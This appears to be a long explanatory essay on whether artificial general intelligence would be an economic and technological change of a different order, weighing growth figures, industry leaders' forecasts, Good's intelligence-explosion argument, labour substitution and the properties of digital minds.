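# Would artificial general intelligence be a change of a different order from past technologies?

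## What exactly is being claimed about AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks, such as reading, planning or learning a new skill. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that AI is in some sense simply the latest general-purpose technology, like electricity, semiconductors and the internet before it. But Jones adds that one can argue this time is different, because automating intelligence may have broader effects than any of those technologies did.

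People who call AGI "different" usually run four claims together:

- The effect would be larger than that of any past technology.
- The effect would come faster.
- AGI would differ in kind, because intelligence is what produces other technologies.
- Firms could produce intelligence in quantity, like a manufactured good.

These four claims concern size, speed, kind and quantity, and each could be true even if the others were false. Farming was a change in size alone. It changed human life more than any earlier technology, but it took thousands of years to spread and could not invent anything. The smartphone was a change in speed alone. Most American adults owned one within ten years of the first iPhone, but *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) counts it among the inventions that left the US growth rate unchanged. History has no clear example of a difference in kind alone, but a hypothetical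 one would be a machine that conceives new drugs unaided, costs as much to run as a large laboratory, and has to wait ten years for each drug's trials. It would be a new kind of technology, but hardly anyone would notice a change in their income.

Calculation is a real example of an increase in quantity alone. Clerks once did it, and chips now do it at almost no cost. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), estimates that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Its owner is not 100 million times more productive, and US growth did not speed up. So the plentiful evidence that machine intelligence is getting cheaper does not by itself show that the economy will grow faster.

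### Definitions of AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 for a book title. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI means a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. He has since called this "minimal AGI", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, and reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. The distinction matters to the claim that AGI would differ in kind from past technologies. A typical person has never invented a technology, so a machine that only matched a typical person would not obviously produce inventions, except perhaps if many copies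 worked at once.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and score systems on ten abilities. They gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. They warn that their score measures "human-level" and not "economy-level" AI, and does not directly predict automation. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes a large economic effect very nearly part of the definition. A rival term, "transformative AI", which jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* traces to Holden Karnofsky and the charity Open Philanthropy, means AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI would have a large effect by definition, so the question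 is whether anyone will build it.

People set such different thresholds for AGI that one person can say it has arrived, another can say it has not, and both can be right. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, attributes some of the confusion to people mixing up two dimensions, generality and level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good.

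Some critics would drop the concept of AGI. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. On this view, there is no single general intelligence, only a range of separate capabilities. 4 gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* has a good reply, which is that a word processor is not a scientific kind either. Word processors do a set of tasks well enough that offices stopped hiring people to do them, and AGI could do the same for a much larger set. This reply defends the claims about size and speed, which only require AGI to do many tasks. It does less to defend the claim about quantity, which treats intelligence as a single substance that a factory can make more of.

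### General-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, take these three criteria from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Steam, electricity and computing are the standard examples. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) adds the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering, so a general-purpose technology need not be a machine.

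Jovanovic and Rousseau compared electricity with computing on all three marks, and neither led on every one. Electricity reached more of the economy, and reached it more evenly. Computing improved much faster, with prices falling at least 100 times as fast as electricity's had, and patents and trademarks surged more strongly during its rise. But computing spread more slowly. They measure each technology's spread from the year it reached 1% of use in the median industry until adoption leveled off. For electricity, that was from 1894 to about 1929. Computing reached 1% in 1971, and its adoption had not leveled off when they wrote. They suggest that the falling price may have helped slow adoption, because a buyer who expects a much cheaper machine next year has a reason to wait.

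One mark of a general-purpose technology is that it prompts further inventions, so AI that only helps people invent would belong to this existing category. Jovanovic and Rousseau hold that most technologies have all three marks to some degree, so that even a general-purpose technology does not differ qualitatively from the rest. To differ in kind, AGI would have to do the inventing itself, which people still did when they had electricity in their laboratories.

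### The 2% baseline

Average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. It collapsed in the Great Depression and rebounded in the Second World War, but it has never stayed far from that trend for long. The period includes electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. Jones finds that none of them appears to have changed the long-run growth rate.

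Small differences in a growth rate become large ones because growth compounds. At a growth rate g, income doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. At 2% that is 0.693 ÷ 0.0198, or 35 years. At 30% it is 0.693 ÷ 0.262, or a little over two and a half. Writers on AI often take 30% a year as the mark of "explosive growth", and some expect it: Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, forecasts at least that much. All the growth of the past 150 years, roughly a twentyfold rise at 2%, would take about eleven years at 30%. (The 2% is income per person. Total output also grows with the population, so the two kinds of figure need keeping apart.)

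The straight line of past growth could mean that the great inventions made less difference than people suppose, or that each of them kept growth from falling. Jones leans toward the second explanation because new ideas get harder to find. An economy with the steam engine and nothing after it would soon have run into diminishing returns. AI might then be the next big idea that keeps the line straight for another fifty years. Jones calls this the pessimistic view and is more persuaded that AI will change things profoundly over about 25 years.

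Growth rates also don't capture everything that affects human welfare, so a technology could be of a different order for welfare even if its effect on income is ordinary. The Conversable Economist post raises the possibility that AI-based research will give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, and that this will matter more to them than any effect AI has on total output.

### Labour share, compute, training and inference

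The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. Machines can do more without their owners receiving a larger share. Jones reports that as computers spread throughout the economy over 25 years, the share of US output paid to their owners fell from about 3% to 2%, because the price of computers fell faster than their number rose.

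Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run an AI system. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers from examples, and inference is every later use of the finished model. A developer pays for training once and for inference each time somebody asks a question. Effective compute adjusts for better methods, so an algorithm that gets the same result with half the calculations doubles the effective compute of the same chips. A trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, so the supply of chips and electricity for inference limits how much machine thinking the world can have at any moment.

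### What would count for and against each claim

The claim about size is the easiest to test, though the test would take decades. It would have strong support if US income per person grew at 4% a year for two decades, twice the long-run rate, without a slump to recover from. Growth of 30% a year would be conclusive. A boom of three or four years would not be enough, because past booms of that length did not change the long-run trend. If AI were used throughout the economy for decades and growth stayed at 2%, that would be strong evidence against the claim, but not conclusive, because nobody could observe how far growth would have fallen without AI.

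The benchmark for speed is electricity, which took 35 years to spread by Jovanovic and Rousseau's measure. AI would be faster if adoption in the typical industry went from 1% to its plateau in, say, fifteen years. Adoption should be measured by how much of the work runs on AI, because counting people who have tried a chatbot would make almost any free product look revolutionary. A long climb like that of computing would count against the claim about speed and in favour of those who regard AI as a "normal technology", but the claim about size could still be true. Jones, for example, concludes in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth could explode, "but slowly", because the tasks that AI cannot yet do would hold back the rest.

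A difference in kind should show up in research first. In Jones's account of growth, living standards depend on the stock of ideas, and ideas come from people, so in the long run income per person can grow only as fast as the number of people looking for ideas. If discoveries kept multiplying while the number of human researchers stayed the same, that link would be broken, which no earlier technology has done. AI would not differ in kind if it only sped up research as better instruments did, with people still choosing the questions. Jones's example is that computers invert matrices very quickly, but humans still decide which matrix to invert. Some evidence already goes beyond that picture. In September 2026 OpenAI put forward a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous questions in mathematics. By OpenAI's account, which AGI Society relays, an unreleased model generated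 the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalized and checked it, so AI did more than carry out a calculation somebody had chosen. But mathematicians had posed the question long before, and a proof needs no laboratory, so the result is better evidence of what AI can do in mathematics than of whether it can run the whole process of invention.

The claim about quantity has the most evidence so far. If it is right, the price of a given standard of output should fall and sales should rise. Taylor (2026), in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, reprints the findings of Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis, who studied the market in which businesses buy inference and found that the price of intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold. They also found that no single model was best for every use and that demand for intelligence varied widely between applications.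 In these respects, intelligence differs from a uniform good such as electric current. The claim would be seriously weakened if buyers found that a thousand more runs of a model added little to the first few, because they would be getting more text without more useful thought.

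## What do industry leaders mean when they speak of orders of magnitude?

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of 1,000. People who run AI companies apply the term to the compute that goes into a model, the price of its output, and its effect on people's income, health and knowledge. Compute and prices have already changed by several orders of magnitude. Effects on that scale are still forecasts, and only the effects can show whether AGI would be a bigger change than electricity or the steam engine.

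### Compute

Counting orders of magnitude became a habit among AI researchers after June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that the effective compute behind the leading models was growing about tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year. He attributed half of that order of magnitude to more and better chips and half to better algorithms, so each multiplied effective compute by about 3.2, the square root of ten. He extended the trend to 2027 and argued that a model might by then do the work of an AI researcher.

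Good data supported the counting of orders of magnitude. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, find that the compute used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. That is a tenfold increase every 17 to 20 months, not counting better algorithms. But the step from more compute to an artificial researcher was a judgement about what capabilities more compute would produce.

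Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This means each tenfold increase in resources adds the same fixed amount of intelligence. Raising spending from $10 million to $100 million would bring the same improvement as raising it from $100 million to $1 billion. Under this rule, ten times the compute gives much less than ten times the intelligence.

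Researchers also use factors of ten to measure what models can do. O'Neill and colleagues report that the difficulty of the tasks models can complete doubles about every seven months, or increases tenfold every two years. They describe this as models becoming more than three times as capable each year, but add that nobody yet knows whether the trend holds for real-world tasks. Even if it does, a model that can handle a task ten times as difficult isn't necessarily worth ten times as much to an employer. A firm that can now hand over a whole project might gain a great deal, while one whose work consists of short tasks might gain nothing.

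### Prices

Altman's second observation is that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months (reposted in Willison, 2025). As evidence, he cites a 150-fold fall in the price per token (the small unit of text AI companies charge for) between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He compares this with Moore's law, the rule of thumb for computer chips, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months. At that pace, a tenfold improvement takes about five years.

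In July 2025 Altman told a conference at the Federal Reserve in Washington that OpenAI had cut the cost of each unit of intelligence by more than a factor of ten in each of the past five years. That compounds to more than 100,000-fold. As Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*, reports, he concluded that the industry was about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter". (Independent measurements of the price fall vary widely with the standard of output chosen.)

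The phrase "too cheap to meter" dates from the early days of nuclear power. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, used it to describe the electricity that he told science writers in New York their children would have. Taken literally, it means that power would cost less than reading meters and sending out bills, so suppliers could charge everyone a flat fee. This never happened with nuclear power, because the plants were expensive to build, and households still pay by the kilowatt-hour.

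At a later infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock, Altman called "too cheap to meter" an old phrase from the energy industry "that didn't quite work". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports that he still wanted intelligence to be too cheap to meter, but also described a future in which people buy it from OpenAI "on a meter", as they buy electricity or water.

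Metering AI can still make sense as its price collapses, because spending is price times quantity. If the price falls tenfold and people use twenty times as much, the total bill doubles. Altman's essay says that lower prices lead to much more use. Gizmodo gives another reason for a meter: compute is finite. If demand grows faster than companies can build data centers, they have to charge more per unit or turn customers away. So a tenfold fall in price is not enough to show whether AI will become a trivial expense, like tap water, or one of the largest items in a company's budget.

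### Effects

The best-known claim about effects comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He told The Guardian in August 2025 that the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster" (Crouse, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*, 2025). He has repeated the figure often. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes his explanation on the podcast 20VC that ten times the speed meant "a decade instead of a century". In a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he multiplied the two tens to get "a hundred X of the Industrial Revolution" and said this was probably an underestimate.

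In July 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* added two more comparisons, describing AGI as not like the internet or mobile phones but "much more akin to the discovery of electricity or fire". Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) covered the essay mainly for its proposal of a US-led body to test advanced models. Hassabis's comparisons differ greatly in size. Electricity spread without lifting US growth above its usual 2% a year, and fire is far older than any record of income. Only the Industrial Revolution, among his comparisons, is both large enough to support a claim of a different order and recent enough to measure.

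Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Those five to ten years would start when "powerful AI" arrives, meaning a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks.

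Amodei argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but they took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes in general. Amodei concludes that with more talent, biology would produce more of these discoveries, and he guesses at least ten times as many per year.

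Amodei also asks why the factor should not be 100. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Some experiments take a fixed time however clever the experimenter is, and some have to wait for the results of others. Although both scenarios imply at least 100 years of progress per year, a delay of a year or two would use up all of a one-year period but only a fraction of a ten-year one.

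Amodei writes that he is "not as confident" that AI can address inequality and economic growth as he is that it can invent fundamental technologies. He calls growth of 20% a year in poor countries a "dream scenario". Half of it would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of new technology. His precedent is East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century.

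### Why ten times the compute does not mean ten times the effect

Altman's third observation is that the social and economic value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". Let intelligence be log R, as in his first observation, where R is the resources spent on a model, and suppose that value is only exponential in intelligence. Then value is proportional to R^b, where b is a constant that would have to be measured. If b is 1, ten times the resources give ten times the value. If b is 0.3, they give twice the value, and if b is 0.1, only 26% more.

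Super-exponential growth would mean that b rises as models improve, so that each further tenfold increase brings a greater return than the last. Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He supports his first two observations with scaling laws and token prices, but he offers no evidence for the third, on which his conclusion about investment rests.

In the speakers' own figures, inputs can change by far more than effects. At the Federal Reserve, Altman cited a price fall of more than 100,000-fold, along with reports from scientists that they were two or three times as productive and from programmers that they were ten times as productive. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and expects them to increase the rate of biological discovery about tenfold. Even one million copies at the lowest of those speeds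 would do as much thinking as ten million people.

According to Summify, an automatic video-summary service, Amodei said in an interview that compute was growing about threefold a year and that he expected economic growth of perhaps 10–20% a year. At those rates, compute would rise about 59,000-fold over a decade, and the economy between 2.6-fold and 6.2-fold.

If Amodei is right about CRISPR, the missing input for 25 years was one good idea, so a small amount of the right kind of thinking would have had a very large effect. A factor of ten in compute could therefore produce a large effect or almost none, depending on what else was holding the work back.

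The same objection applies to Altman's most dramatic forecast, that anyone in 2035 should be able to call on intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025. With about eight billion people in the world, that is an increase of almost ten orders of magnitude for each person. But what people could do with this capacity would also depend on their other resources, such as how much land a farmer has.

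### Ten times the Industrial Revolution, worked through

Hassabis gives no unit for his "ten times", so anyone checking it has to choose one. Income per person is the obvious choice. Suppose the Industrial Revolution roughly doubled income per person in Britain over a century, which is growth of about 0.7% a year. The world as a whole grew more slowly at first. According to *Eureka all day long* (2025), an article on AI and growth, world output rose by 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1820, or about 80% in all, and some of that growth came from a larger population.

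If income doubled, the gain was 100%. Ten times that gain is 1,000%, which would bring income to eleven times its starting level. To get there in ten years, income would have to grow 27% a year (11^(1/10) ≈ 1.27). This result does not depend much on the assumption about Britain. If income had risen by only half during the Industrial Revolution, the same calculation would give 20% a year, and if it had tripled, 36%.

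"Ten times the Industrial Revolution" could also mean ten industrial revolutions in a row, each doubling income. Ten doublings multiply income by 2^10, or 1,024. Fitting them into a decade requires growth of 100% a year.

Hassabis's "hundred X" could mean either, since both could be called a hundredfold increase in speed. In the elevenfold case, people gain on average 100% of their original income each year, compared with 1% during the Industrial Revolution. In the case of ten doublings, income doubles every year instead of every century. Ten doublings would leave people about 93 times as rich as an elevenfold increase would.

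A more modest reading assumes the same speed of change but a smaller total effect. If AGI brought one more doubling of income in ten years, income would grow by 7.2% a year. Of the three readings, only this one has precedents. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, points out that China, Japan and South Korea all had long stretches of growth at around 7%. But they were catching up with richer countries and could adopt existing technology, whereas a country at the frontier would need new technology to grow as fast. At 7% growth, Harford adds, people who became parents at 30 could expect their children to grow up to be eight times richer than them.

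Other people in the industry have given growth rates directly, and OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects several. Amodei has spoken of 10–15% a year, and Aschenbrenner wrote that growth could reach 30% a year "and beyond" in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. The table compares these rates with the readings of Hassabis's figure. The last column starts from US output of about $75,000 per person, the figure Amodei uses, and assumes a constant population.

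| Reading or forecast | Growth per year | Multiple after ten years | US output per person after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trend of the past 150 years | 2% | 1.2 | $91,000 |
| One doubling in a decade | 7.2% | 2 | $150,000 |
| Amodei's forecast | 10–15% | 2.6–4.0 | $195,000–$303,000 |
| Ten times the gain of one doubling | 27% | 11 | $825,000 |
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | 30% | 13.8 | $1.03 million |
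| Ten doublings, or Douglas's "doublings" every year | 100% | 1,024 | $77 million |

Output of $77 million per person is hard to take seriously as a forecast for the 2030s, so the elevenfold reading is more charitable. It is also close to what others mean by an order of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) apply the phrase to the growth rate and ask whether AI could make growth about ten times as fast. World output grew by an average of 2.8% a year in the 20th century, so a tenfold increase would mean growth of 28% a year. They conclude that this acceleration is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour.

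In *AI and explosive growth redux*, the research group Epoch AI simulates the economy and finds that growth can pass 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of all economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50–70% of them. Hassabis's elevenfold rise would fall between these two growth rates, and would require AI to take over a large part of the world's work within a few years.

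Many economists expect much smaller effects. Wachter and Wachter, who study what AI would do to financial markets, cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by 0.7 percentage points over ten years, or less than a tenth of a point a year. Their own central expectation is long-run growth of about 7% a year, with a wide margin of risk. O'Neill and colleagues say most of the disagreement arises because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. They add that the low estimates consider only what recent models can do. If so, the two sides are largely forecasting the effects of different technologies, and a better economic model would not resolve the disagreement.

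Income is also only one unit, and a factor of ten makes no sense for some others. In the full transcript of the 20VC interview, which Versolexis published, Hassabis credits the Industrial Revolution with modern medicine and puts child mortality before it at 40%. A rate of 40% can fall by at most 40 points, and rich countries have already made nearly all of that gain. Life expectancy is less constrained, but the gain Amodei suggests is still far less than ten times that of the 20th century. He notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 years in that century and suggests that a compressed 21st century might double it again, to 150. Ten times the 20th-century gain would add 350 years.

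### What the speakers concede

All three company heads qualify their forecasts, in some cases substantially. Hassabis told 20VC that AI is "a bit overhyped" today and for the next year, though still underappreciated over a ten-year span. He said AGI still requires several advances, including learning continuously after training, planning over long periods, and better memory. He called present systems "jagged intelligences" because they can do remarkable things when asked one way but fail at elementary ones when asked slightly differently. He also said larger models still bring substantial returns, though somewhat smaller ones than at first.

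At Stanford, Hassabis said he was astounded that economists were sceptical and kept asking where AI would show up in GDP. He expects AGI in around 2030, so ordinary growth in 2026 is not evidence against his forecast. For now, however, the economists' question is a fair one for anyone who compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, whose importance is clear largely because it did raise output. In the same conversation, Hassabis criticized some of his peers for being "way too certain" and said there was "just huge uncertainty".

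Altman's essay is more cautious than its best-known lines. He writes that AGI is in one sense "just another tool" in a long series that includes electricity and the internet, but that in another sense it is hard not to say that this time is different. He expects the world to change gradually and unevenly, with some industries changing very little and science perhaps changing most. The software agent he describes has the skill of an engineer with a few years' experience, needs a lot of supervision, and will not have the biggest new ideas. He then asks the reader to imagine a million of them. A million such agents would greatly increase the amount of engineering done, but they would not obviously supply the new ideas that long-run growth depends on.

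Amodei introduced his predictions as guesses that "could very easily be wrong", but he has since grown more confident about the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared AI's effect on politics to that of nuclear weapons and the Industrial Revolution, and wrote that "extremely rapid" economic growth could follow once AI did most cognitive tasks far better than people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower progress on safety grounds but still held that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. That period runs from 2026, rather than from whenever powerful AI arrives, as in the 2024 essay, so the prediction can be checked between 2031 and 2036.

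## Why might general intelligence differ in kind from earlier technologies?

Hassabis, Altman and Amodei mostly forecast how much AGI would change and how soon. The claim that AGI would be a new kind of technology is older than their companies. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that intelligent machines would take over invention, which people had always done. Later writers have added arguments about jobs, the properties of digital minds and AI speeding up its own development.

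### Machines that design machines

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument takes only a few lines, which Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes. Its steps are:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
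2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. So once people have built one, they need not invent anything else.

Good called the resulting series of ever better machines an "intelligence explosion", and the first of them "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge (1993) includes this condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but Chalmers's quotation leaves it out.

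Chalmers argues that a machine better than people at designing machines could improve on itself. If people built it, it is no better than the best machine people can build, and a better designer could presumably build something better than that.

The argument requires a much stronger machine than AGI, which only has to match a typical person. Chalmers connects the two with further premises. He holds that AI as intelligent as an average person would lead within decades to AI more intelligent than any person, and that this would lead, again within decades, to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He bases the timing of the step past human level on the way computer technology has always advanced.

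One objection is that earlier inventions improved thinking too. Writing let people store what they knew, print made copies cheap, and computers took over calculation, but people still did the inventing. In the Fortune article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) predicted that the computer would be remembered for letting the US economy "maintain the secular growth rate" (the long-run rate), and the rate has held.

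Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, compare AI with writing and print and try to express the difference mathematically. In their model, the output of thinking is A × C^α × K^β × E^γ, where C is people's mental capacity, K is the knowledge they can reach, E is their effort, A is a constant, and the exponents add up to one. Writing and print increased K, while AI increases C and E. If all three exponents are a third, doubling knowledge raises output by 26%, and doubling both capacity and effort raises it by 59%.

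This makes AI a larger improvement than print, but not obviously a different kind. In both cases output rises once, by a fixed multiple, and then stays there. Fang and his colleagues also assume which inputs each technology increases, without testing this. Ordinary computers surely multiplied effort as well, but they do not appear in the equations.

A better answer to the objection is that tools such as books and calculators only helped human thinkers, whose number is limited, whereas AI could add to the supply of researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. If AI did 1% as much research as people do, and its contribution grew 25-fold a year while theirs grew by 4%, it would do about a quarter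 as much as people after one year and almost six times as much after two.

But the calculation only works if machine thinking can replace human research, not just assist it. If people still have to choose the questions or run the trials, the number of researchers will still limit the pace of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in fields that need little besides reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and least in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as particle physics and drug development.

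In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good expected medicine to make "giant strides every month" once machines could design their successors, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. But he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but by the standards of gifted people most of the work would seem uninspired. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling.

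The date was far too early, but his description of machines below the ceiling fits the chatbots of the early 2020s fairly well. AI has since passed that ceiling, at least in mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem among the things AI can already do, though only at great expense.

### Workers with nowhere to move

The second argument is about jobs. When past machines took over a task, workers moved to tasks that no machine could do. A machine that could learn any task could learn those too, as well as any new ones people invented, so the workers it replaced would have no tasks left to move to.

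Economists since David Ricardo in 1821 have discussed machines that substitute directly for labour. In a 1962 essay, Good listed unemployment among the problems intelligent machines would create, because they would design cheap robots to do physical work. He hoped the machines would also suggest solutions.

Fears that machines will cause mass unemployment have a poor record. In 1964, Burck was already dismissing the belief that computers would put so many people out of work that the government would have to intervene on a massive scale. New kinds of work kept appearing, and in *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025) expect AI to create more. They point out that automating some of a worker's tasks can make the remaining ones more productive. But they add that if many people can do those remaining tasks, wages and employment can fall even as productivity rises.

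The record of past technologies creating new jobs is weaker evidence than it looks, because those machines could not learn the new jobs. Computers created work for web designers, and for years no computer could design a website. If a machine could have learned web design, firms would have compared the cost of training a person for months with the cost of running another copy of the trained machine. For employment, the number of new tasks matters less than whether people can learn them more cheaply than machines can.

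Some work would survive even then, because customers want a person to do it. Computers have beaten the world's best chess players since the 1990s, but people still watch humans play. People may also prefer humans for live music, religious ministry and much of the care for small children. But this part of the economy would have to grow many times larger to employ most of today's office workers, and nobody knows whether customers would want that much of it.

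"Nowhere to move" is also too strong for AGI as usually defined, which covers cognitive tasks. Plumbers and nurses would keep their jobs until robots could do the physical work. And if chips are scarce, their owners will use them where they earn most and leave other work to people. But a general learner would certainly limit pay. If an AI bookkeeper costs $2 an hour to run and anyone can hire one, no employer has a reason to pay a person $30 an hour for the same bookkeeping. So the argument is better put as a claim about wages than about jobs disappearing.

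### The properties of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, list six advantages of digital intelligence over biological intelligence:

- **Input and output speed.** A language model can take in several books in seconds.
- **Processing speed.** More compute lets a model think faster, or follow many lines of thought side by side.
- **Memory.** A model can keep far more in mind at once than a person can. Current models have already memorized large parts of the internet.
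- **Independence from particular hardware.** An AI system can move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps even while it is running, or spread itself over several.
- **Lossless copying.** A copy has everything the original has learned. Its owner can also back it up, pause it and start it again later.
- **Sharing of experience.** One copy's records can be used to train the others. Copies of the same model can even pool the raw adjustments that learning makes to their internal numbers.

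The argument is that the gap between digital and human workers will keep widening, because all six of these advantages grow with compute, compute is growing fast, and people cannot scale up their brains to match. Genewein and colleagues, like Aschenbrenner, estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, so each copy of a model running today could become ten billion copies, which is more than the number of people alive. They add that the most advanced models might each need much more compute, which would reduce the number of copies.

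Most of the properties on the list are true of any software. A spreadsheet is fast, has a perfect memory, runs on any modern computer and copies without loss, but nobody considers it a new kind of worker. Combining these properties with general ability would be new. Lossless copying matters most, because human skill is so hard to reproduce. Training a surgeon takes well over a decade, and training a second takes just as long. Farach and colleagues make the same contrast, putting the cost of duplicating a model near zero and the cost of duplicating a person at infinity. Running each copy of a model still costs money.

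Digital minds have disadvantages too. Genewein and colleagues note that analog computation could in principle use less energy. They also describe Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they communicate slowly and so have to compress what they know. A machine that can exchange everything it knows might never need to develop such models.

A more serious problem is that copies make the same mistakes. If one copy misreads a contract, a thousand copies will probably misread it too, so their agreement adds almost no information. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging the judgements of n copies is only as good as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent judges, a hundred are worth 4.8, and even a million are worth fewer than five. Shared errors may also cause essential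 institutions that depend on the same models to fail together instead of one at a time, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*

The formula applies to copies that judge the same question. A million copies that each translate a different document do a million times as much work as one copy, and make about a million times as many errors. Copies can also search for an answer in different places, and if the answer is easy to check, as a formal proof is, only one copy needs to succeed. Counting copies therefore overstates their ability most in matters of judgement, where it is hard to tell a good answer from a bad one. Much scientific research consists of such judgements, including the choice of what to study.

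Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that two scientists who work independently produce about twice as much as one, but two who communicate very well produce far more. He expected the parts of a large machine to have complete access to one another, so making the machine n times as large should raise its scientific output by a factor of much more than n. Good had made a similar point in 1962 about committees, whose members have to communicate by speech.

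Genewein and colleagues attribute the success of human groups mainly to working in parallel and to differences between specialists. Copies of an AI system are excellent at working in parallel, but they start out identical. Developers could train some copies as specialists or give them different instructions, but Genewein and colleagues say it is an open research question how far that would make up for the lack of variety.

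### Feedback and the intelligence explosion

The fourth argument is that progress in AI speeds up further progress, because better AI can do more of the research that produces better AI. Electricity also did this to some extent, since electric tools helped to build power stations, but people still had to work out how to design better stations.

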